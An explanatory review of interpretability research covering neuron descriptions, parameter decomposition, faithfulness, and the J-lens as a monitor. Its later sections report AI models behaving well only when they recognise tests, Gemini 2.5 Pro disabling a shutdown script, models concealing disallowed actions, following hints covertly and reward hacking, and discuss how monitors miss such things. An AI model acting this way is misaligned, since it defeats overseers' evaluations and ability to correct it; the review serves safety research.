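For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in most current language models compute

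a = SiLU(g) × u,

where g and u are two weighted sums of the residual stream. SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative, so g acts as a gate. When the gate is open, a has the same sign as u, and the neuron adds its output vector or subtracts it.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to neurons that start with one meaning and add related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might consider its inputs unrelated. People might also see a connection that isn't there, because they can usually think of a link between two things after the fact. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other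 voyages and to steam engines.

### Descriptions that predict firing

A description is more convincing if someone who has only the description can predict what the neuron will do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes", each with its own function. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team evaluated in three ways:

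- **Detection.** Given the description, another model predicted whether a passage would make the neuron fire, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- **Simulation.** The model predicted the neuron's strength token by token where it was highly active. Using these predictions in place of the real activations undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against a ceiling on how much damage could be undone.
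- **Writing.** The model wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly lenient, since the description "ships" would separate *Titanic* passages from most random text. Simulation requires more detail. If removing a neuron does 100 units of damage and the ceiling is 80, a score of 73% means the description undoes about 58 units. The description fails to account for the other 22 of the 80, even though the neuron's real activation and output vector are known exactly.

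These results mostly concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their activations, and that the neuron descriptions were also most precise there.

### Removing the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues tested how much the weak activations matter by removing them from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B while it ran. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

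Average loss can look good even when predictions on harder tokens are poor, because it includes many tokens that are easy to predict. Reasoning seems to have needed more than the strongest activations, since Tigges and colleagues restored it with what they call "double-negative" activations. The name presumably refers to cases where g and u are both negative. SiLU is slightly below zero for negative inputs, so g = −1 and u = −2 give SiLU(g) × u ≈ −0.27 × −2 = 0.54. The gate is nearly closed, so the activation is weak, and a rule that keeps only the strongest activations would tend to remove it.

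inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the 92.2% leaves out part of the model. Each layer also has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it whole. Counting the shared expert, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

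The same test on 23 open models gave a more serious reason for doubt, because larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
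| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Given these counts, a complete account of one token in a large model would be extremely long, even with a perfect description of every neuron. The counts don't show that individual neurons are hard to interpret, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% figure. Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons than preserving the whole prediction, and inneratom-ai credits earlier work with showing that neuron circuits can be sparse and faithful.

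The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In mixture-of-experts models, an expert's neurons respond most strongly to only a few distinct tokens, but they receive only the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

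testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire results came from. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tested, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may not be enough. The post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. These seem like the right tests, particularly for weak activations. An activation that makes little difference on ordinary text could still matter on one of these inputs.

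### What a neuron adds

Researchers usually describe a neuron by the texts that make it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead looks at what a neuron contributes to the model's output, using the J-lens to read its output vector as a list of words. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in text about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

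Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, tested three common objections to neurons by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers:

- **A neuron mixes unrelated concepts.** In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.
- **The meaning of a direction changes between layers.** A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.
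- **Facts are spread over many neurons.** It usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% is compatible with the older observations because it describes what neurons add, while those observations describe when neurons fire. The "John" neuron adds the same concept in two unrelated kinds of text, so a researcher must know both kinds to predict when it will fire. The J-lens may also miss part of what a neuron adds. In Claude, a measure of line width guided line breaks without appearing in the J-lens lists, so a neuron that added both "John" and something like line width might seem to add only "John".

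The result on facts leaves a similar gap. Knowing that forty neurons all relate to the Eiffel Tower doesn't explain how they combine to produce "Paris", or why changing five of them makes no difference.

Neurons can be useful without a full account of how they combine. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the activations steered models about as well as trained methods did.

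### Dividing the weights into components

Neurons are units that a network's designers chose. In parameter decomposition, researchers instead use training to split the weights into components, aiming for each to do one thing. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version of the method. Each component had as many parameters as the whole network, and the components had to add up to the original weights. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how important each component was, then trained the sum of the most important ones to reproduce the network's original output.

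Storing many copies of a network is expensive, and gradients give only a first-order estimate of importance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced the copies with much smaller components and estimated importance by removing components at random. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this to a complete language model. They write each weight matrix as

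W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each component takes the dot product of the activation with a vector v and multiplies a vector u by the result. For example, a matrix that turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, 3x₂) has one component that doubles the first entry and another that triples the second. On the input (1, 0), the second component outputs zero, so removing it doesn't change the matrix's output.

Δ is whatever the components miss. Like the error nodes in an attribution graph, it makes the sum exact however poor the components are. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore train Δ to be small and require the network to work without it. Training goes roughly as follows:

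1. A separate neural network gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token.
2. The researchers multiply each component by a number between g and 1. A component with importance 1 stays as it is, while one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear.
3. They choose these numbers at random in some runs. In others, they search for the numbers that do the most damage.
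4. They measure how far the output moves from the original, using KL divergence.

The objective is a weighted sum of five terms:

loss = β₁ × (damage in the worst case found) + β₂ × (damage with random numbers) + β₃ × (total importance) + β₄ × (frequency penalty) + β₅ × (size of Δ).

Searching for the worst case matters when components cancel. Suppose A adds 5 to a logit and B subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both might seem unimportant under a simpler test. Shrinking them by independent random amounts changes the logit by 1.7 on average. The worst case, removing one and keeping the other, changes it by 5, which strongly pushes training toward marking both as important.

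The frequency penalty discourages components that are important on many tokens. Without it, training could merge two unrelated mechanisms into one component. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a component seemed to do one job when its reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

### How well the components work

The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Training left 9,972 components in use, and an average of 205 were important at each position. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed Δ and ran the model with different sets of components. They also converted each loss into the share of the original training that the model had needed to reach that loss.

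| Components in the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Components shrunk by random permitted amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A small increase in loss can correspond to a lot of training. Keeping only the important components raises the loss by about 8%, and the resulting model is no better than the original was after 12% of its training. The 2.9% rise that Tigges and colleagues accepted would bring this model's loss to 2.79, which is between the rows for 82% and 27%. The relationship between loss and training could be very different for a model as large as Qwen.

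In the worst case, the KL divergence rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of search to 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. One reason may be that a worst case can line up thousands of tiny effects that normally cancel, a difficulty that also arose in the proofs for small networks. Still, nobody has established how much robustness is enough to call the components faithful.

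Many of the components are interpretable. In the second layer's attention, one component responds to certain verb forms, such as "is", and interacts with another to detect "it" followed by such a verb. Attention components typically span several heads, so studying the heads one at a time would split up each component's function. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model's weights by hand to change part of how it predicts emotions, which is a stronger test of understanding than labelling examples.

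The components gave a lower loss than transcoders trained in the usual way with the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective, although the transcoders did worse when the evaluation differed from their training.

The network that computes importance is not part of the language model. It can indicate which 205 components are necessary for a token, but it doesn't explain what makes them necessary.

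The number of components also bears on the superposition debate. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, points out that the MLPs use fewer components than they have neurons. Even the total of 9,972 components, which includes those in attention, is smaller than the model's 12,288 MLP neurons. Linsefors, one of Bushnaq's coauthors, expects superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for it, but not in the neurons, where it would add too much noise. If that is right, a readable set of neurons would still communicate through a residual stream in superposition.

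### Weights that are irrelevant or harmful

Crowding in the residual stream can create strong connections that serve no purpose. In an Anthropic study, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They calculated each unit's direct effect on every other unit, which they call a virtual weight. For example, the virtual weight from an input token to an output token combines what the input token writes to the residual stream with what the output token reads from it.

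The network's vocabulary of 4,096 tokens gives 16.8 million such pairs, but only 2.1 million numbers determine their virtual weights. Training can't adjust each pair's weight separately, so a change that strengthens a useful connection can strengthen a useless one too. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weights" for connections that are irrelevant or harmful.

One example comes from the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the network has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The network still gets the answer right because its paths disagree about everything else. The direct path favours "Mrs", attention favours "ely" and the MLP favours "ATION", but all three give "E" a fairly high score. With invented numbers:

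| Path | E | Mrs | ely | ATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| MLP | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

Turner and colleagues use two measures to sort the weights. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the output probabilities:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(a),

where a is the weight's contribution to each logit and the variance gives each token its predicted probability p. If a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5, the result is 0.125. If the token's probability is 0.001, the result is only 0.0005. A large weight can therefore be ineffective if it promotes a token that the other paths have already ruled out. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

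A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove it. Helpfulness is negative for a harmful weight, such as the one to "utions". Measuring it precisely takes a lot of data because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

The most effective weights in a sample of 1,111 were all helpful. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so effectiveness alone can't separate them. Effectiveness is still a much better guide than size to which weights a researcher can remove. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

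The remaining weights are far from a readable program. Dividing the network into tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs expanded it to 331 million virtual weights, so 15% of them is still about 50 million. In a larger sample, nearly half of the weights helped at least slightly on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million, more than the number of parameters in the original network. They suspect that a better choice of units would help more than a better way of ranking weights. The transcoder also leaves an error, though the weights from input tokens to output tokens don't depend on it.

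"Irrelevant" here means irrelevant on the training data. If an unusual prompt made "utions" plausible after "IN", that weight could affect the answer. An explanation that leaves out interference weights might therefore be easier to read but less faithful on the kinds of text that testingthewaters lists.

### Exact parts, unexplained interactions

A division can be exact and still explain only part of the network, because we can add up the parts without knowing what sets their strengths or what they do together. One feature in Turner and colleagues' network fires on new lines in computer code. It depends on attention to detect code, and negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop it from firing on them. Its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel. Reading only the largest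 weights therefore wrongly suggests that the feature tracks position, even though every weight is known exactly.

Correct descriptions of two parts, each tested alone at one strength, are also not enough to predict their combined effect. Hewitt (2026) showed this in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* by training pairs of steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Each vector steered the model towards its own task, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated one. Hewitt also trained a single vector that produced four different behaviours at four strengths. Since Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, the result doesn't show how often a model's own neurons or components interact this way.

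## When a partial explanation is enough

Nobody has a complete explanation of a large language model, so researchers have to decide what they can conclude from partial ones. Many conclusions don't require a complete explanation, but a true explanation of one part of a model can still mislead researchers about the whole, as with Hewitt's steering vectors.

### Definitions of faithfulness and omitted steps

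Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the idea that a network's internal computation is already an explanation of its outputs. They call this the ur-explanation, from a German prefix meaning "original". They consider a researcher's explanation faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation, which they judge by comparing the explanation's states with the network's activations at each layer. They also want explanations detailed enough to run as a program, with stages that researchers can locate in the network.

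The definition doesn't settle how to score an explanation that omits some layers' states or gives only part of a state. Suppose the activations at three layers are 2, 5 and 9, and an explanation correctly gives 2 and 9 but omits the 5. If we compare only the states it gives, it scores perfectly, but so would an explanation that gives no states. If we count omissions as errors, it fails at one layer in three. That rule would also give the J-space a low score because the J-space accounts for so little of the variance, even though swapping the J-space component changed most answers to two-hop questions. A single scale of faithfulness can't distinguish an explanation that gets a state wrong from one that omits it.

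Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn in order to generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this conjecture is true. It doesn't cover everything in a network, since they accept that a model may have memorised some answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb. Some of what a partial explanation leaves out might therefore have no explanation much shorter than itself.

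*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* deals with omissions directly by allowing an interpretation to describe some components and not others. For each component f that it does describe, a reader should be able to reconstruct what f does from the description, with an error of at most ε:

d(f, reconstruction of f) ≤ ε.

This excludes descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which is true of every component and so doesn't help explain any of them. If every component has a description that passes with no error, combining the reconstructions reproduces the behaviour of the whole network. That guarantee is lost if some components have no description, and it weakens if ε is above zero, because later layers can amplify early errors. For example, an error of 0.01 grows to about 10 after ten layers that each double it.

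The same paper gives a precise way to decide how much an explanation can leave out. It adds the length of the explanation to the length of the corrections needed to recover the network's behaviour from it. The best explanation is the shortest one whose corrections stay under a limit. The researcher using the explanation chooses this limit, because the theory does not set one. For example, if explanation A takes 100 pages and needs 300 pages of corrections, while B takes 250 pages and needs 50, then A is better under a limit of 400 and B under a limit of 100.

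Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, focus more on what researchers can conclude from each kind of evidence. They draw on neuroscience, where researchers have often concluded too much from a true finding about one part of the brain. If researchers briefly silence a song region in a zebra finch's brain, its singing immediately worsens, but if they destroy the region, the singing later recovers. Brief silencing also disrupts downstream regions, so researchers can conclude from it that the song region has an effect, but not what the region does.

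Another of their examples concerns a region on each side of a mouse's brain that is active while the mouse prepares a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its normal activity quickly returned, but when they silenced both, normal activity did not return before the mouse had to move. Either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Someone who studied only one side could describe its activity correctly without knowing that the other side can restore it.

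Hu and colleagues therefore separate three steps: from showing that a network contains information to showing that it uses it, from showing that a component has an effect to showing what job it does, and from describing the jobs of single components to describing how they depend on each other. They don't expect one study to take all three. On this view, a partial explanation is acceptable if the researcher claims only as much as the evidence supports.

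### Covering more inputs or making fewer errors

An explanation can also be partial because it applies to only some inputs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) measured how an explanation's accuracy changes as it covers more inputs. They trained GPT-2 small to do two tasks perfectly: adding three numbers from 1 to 10 and evaluating logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)".

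They used interchange interventions, the swaps that test causal abstraction, to compare the network with several algorithms. Up to layer 4, the network stored the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it had added them all. Between those layers, no algorithm with a real intermediate step was accurate on every input. The algorithm that adds the first two numbers and then the third fitted better than those that add in other orders, probably because GPT-2 has access to earlier numbers at each position but not to later ones. Within the same layer, the network seemed to have reached different stages of the addition on different inputs.

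A score of, say, 70% is hard to interpret in this situation. Pîslar and colleagues point out that it could mean a mostly correct algorithm or a completely misleading one. Their solution is to assign each input to whichever algorithm suits it. They assign any inputs left over to a trivial algorithm that goes straight from the question to the answer. The trivial algorithm passes every test and explains nothing, so they measure the strength of an explanation by how little it uses it:

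strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm ÷ all inputs).

These are the results for the logic task, at layer 10:

| Required accuracy on interventions | Inputs covered by one algorithm | Inputs covered by a combination |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% or less | 75% or 88% in the best-reported cases |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |

The full coverage at 80% is less useful than it looks because the answer is always true or false, so a wrong algorithm can often get it right by chance. The test at 80% also failed to distinguish the steps of a method that applies the outer "not" last from those of a method that first moves it inside the brackets.

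The perfect scores also call for caution. Pîslar and colleagues chose which inputs to cover by looking at the results of the interventions, and for each algorithm they counted only swaps between inputs assigned to it. If an algorithm covers 32 of the 64 possible inputs, its perfect score covers 496 of the 2,016 possible pairs, about a quarter. The procedure also produces a list of inputs, not a rule for assigning new ones. A list is enough for 64 inputs, but a language model will almost always receive text that isn't on the list.

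### The pragmatic view

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why Nanda's team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now picks problems that matter for safety and measures its progress on tasks with a clear result, such as finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. The team tries simple methods first and develops complicated ones only if those fail.

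Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers understood very little of the rest of what the model was doing.

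The experiment was enough to show that the 0% was misleading, but not that 8% was the true rate, since the subtraction only partly solved the problem. The DeepMind team also considers it hard to verify that a change in behaviour comes from removing the model's awareness of the test rather than from a side effect of the intervention.

The team gives several reasons to think that complete explanations are far out of reach. Dictionaries such as sparse autoencoders leave a large error that shows no sign of going away, and self-repair makes the results of ablations hard to interpret. Models also now do much of their work over long conversations in which they choose words at random and call other software, so the algorithm to be explained is far more complicated. Nanda had already taken this position in September 2025. The podcast host Robert Wiblin reported after an interview that Nanda thought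 the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes a passage in which Nanda doubts that researchers will ever understand enough of a model to give robust guarantees about it.

Google DeepMind's team sees ambitious work as one bet among several and doesn't argue that it should stop. The team wants researchers to judge it by its results on practical tasks instead of by reconstruction error, because nobody knows how useful it is to reduce the error if it remains substantial. The coverage figures above have the same weakness. A rise from 50% to 88% is clearly an improvement, but it doesn't show what the explanation can now be used for.

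Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has turned towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

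One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. According to Lindsey, investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" or what in the context led to its decision. Researchers can often answer those questions about one incident without explaining everything else the model does.

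### The case for complete explanations

Complete explanations were supposed to do more than solve known problems. In an early paper on transformer circuits, quoted by testingthewaters, Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse-engineering would explain current safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate those of future models. Practical tasks are a good way to measure progress on known problems, but researchers can't design a task around a problem they don't know about. Searching for a hidden goal partly avoids this, because the searchers don't know the goal. But someone still chose that goal and trained the model to have it, and goals that arise by accident may be harder to find.

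*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, raises a related objection that if interpretability methods have to beat simpler methods on a metric, the ones that survive will be those that score well, not those that produce understanding. Google DeepMind's partial answer is that a task can test understanding. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model behaves deceptively should be able to find a very small change to the prompt that stops it. This is a reasonable test of a single explanation, but it is less useful for showing which methods will eventually lead to better explanations.

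Some readers commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* think that the demand for practical results would discourage important science. One asks how Newton or Darwin could have predicted their theories' effects on the world, particularly before they had the theories. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, practical steps. The DeepMind team agrees that part of the field should do open-ended research, but expects too many researchers to choose it anyway because they find it appealing.

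The two sides also disagree about whether complete explanations are possible. Cammarata thinks researchers turned to trained dictionaries because they mistakenly believed networks were tangled. If neurons are already readable, researchers can study the network itself and use many AI agents to test explanations of it. This would remove the error that dictionaries leave, which is one obstacle on the DeepMind team's list, but it wouldn't remove self-repair or simplify long interactions. Counts by inneratom-ai also suggest that an account of a single token could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

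### Presence, cause and absence

A partial explanation can support some kinds of claim better than others. A presence claim is that a model represents something, such as the fact that it is taking a test. A cause claim is that this representation caused some behaviour. An absence claim is that the model contains nothing else of concern.

Researchers can support a claim that something is present in a model without explaining the rest of the model, because whatever else the model contains, the thing they found is still there. The main risk is that they have misidentified it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before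 release, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested and didn't say so.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the describing model can invent thoughts and that nobody can trace which part of the activation led to a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. The J-lens needs similar checks, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey filter spurious words out of the J++ lens's lists. Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence if they would fail for different reasons. Nanda suspects that these language descriptions and the J-lens both depend on how the model represents its vocabulary. If so, their agreement is still evidence, but weaker than agreement between unrelated methods.

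Showing that something caused an output requires an intervention, but the rest of the network only has to keep running and doesn't need to be explained. In the earlier function f = 3a + 2b + 4ab, a researcher who knows nothing about b can raise a, see the output rise and correctly conclude that a caused it. But with the other value of b, the same change would have lowered the output. A partial explanation can therefore establish what caused one output and still lead to a wrong prediction about the next.

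The result can also hold under the intervention but not in the network's normal operation, as with the MLP direction that Makelov and colleagues found. Testing a causal claim doesn't always require access to the network's activations. Google DeepMind describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

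A partial explanation is less suited to showing that something is absent from a model, because it could be in the part the explanation doesn't describe. Finding nothing worrying in the readable part is good evidence of absence only if anything worrying would have appeared there. Suppose a model recognises that it is being tested in 10% of conversations, and a monitor flags 60% of those conversations and 6% of the others. A flag raises the probability of recognition from 10% to 53%, but the lack of a flag lowers it only to 4.5%. Among 10,000 conversations without a flag, the model would still have recognised about 450 as tests.

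That calculation also assumes that the researchers know how often the monitor misses. They can measure this only for problems they have examples of, which excludes problems nobody has thought of. A claim that "anything of concern" is absent covers those too, so even an excellent record on known problems can't establish it.

A partial explanation can, however, disprove a claim that a model lacks something. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, then check that it does worse on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap studied models trained to forget material about cyberattacks and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining neurons helped to show how. Low test scores had suggested that the knowledge was gone, and the researchers needed to find only some of it to refute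 that.

Researchers can make narrower claims of absence if they test the remainder directly. Gurnee and colleagues did this for two-hop questions by swapping the remainder while holding the J-space coordinates fixed. A proved bound is better because it applies to every input the proof covers, but such proofs exist only for small networks. In both cases, researchers have to specify the effect they want to rule out.

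A complete explanation would not automatically solve this problem either. It would make it possible to search for anything dangerous, but someone would still have to do the searching and recognise a danger that consists of many harmless-looking parts.

### The J-lens as a monitor

Gurnee and colleagues say that reading the J-space is not enough to monitor a model's alignment. In their experiments, Claude kept track of line width and continued text in the right language without relying on the J-space, so a behaviour that had become equally routine might not appear in the J-lens lists. The lists also include only concepts that correspond to a single token, and many harmful plans probably don't.

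Nanda considers the lens better for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. In one of Anthropic's case studies, the lists suggested that a model had interpreted part of its input as a prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model's instructions), an explanation Nanda would not have thought of at first. A method that is often wrong can still be valuable for generating hypotheses, since missing a lead can end an investigation and checking a false one only takes some time. Nanda expects the lens to raise many false alarms if it is used to monitor for hidden deception. If it indicated that a model had recognised a test without saying so, Nanda would think this moderately more likely.

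Few measurements compare how well the lens and simpler methods detect a hidden behaviour. A commenter on Nanda's review tested the lens on a model based on Qwen2.5 7B that sometimes followed hints in its prompts without mentioning them. The correct label was known for every example, and the commenter had decided in advance how large a lead over a simple baseline would count as a success. The lens scored 0.746 on new examples and a classifier based only on word frequencies scored 0.690, which was a smaller lead than the commenter had required.

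The commenter also removed the hints from the prompts but kept the old labels. A detector of hint-following should then do no better than guessing, because there were no hints to follow. The lens scored 0.591, with an uncertainty range of 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter described this as chance, but the whole range is above 0.5, which is the score for guessing if the test used the usual scale for detectors. Some of the original 0.746 may therefore reflect which questions tended to have hint-following answers, rather than the hidden behaviour itself. This is one informal test on a small model, so it is weak evidence of how the lens would do on Claude.

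The lens still scored 0.620 when the commenter removed the model's written reasoning, compared with 0.59 when the commenter removed a random stretch of text of the same length. A monitor that works without written reasoning would be especially useful if models write down less of it, but this score is too low to rely on.

Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detect known problems better than neurons or sparse autoencoder features do, and may well beat the lens too. Readable methods have done better in audits, where the investigator doesn't know what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read descriptions of its activations did better than agents with baseline methods, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. In a similar test by Gurnee and colleagues, an auditing agent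 did moderately better with the J-lens than with sparse autoencoders, according to Nanda's review. It was much worse at detecting reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Nanda suggests that the word "reward" may be too ambiguous to reveal it.
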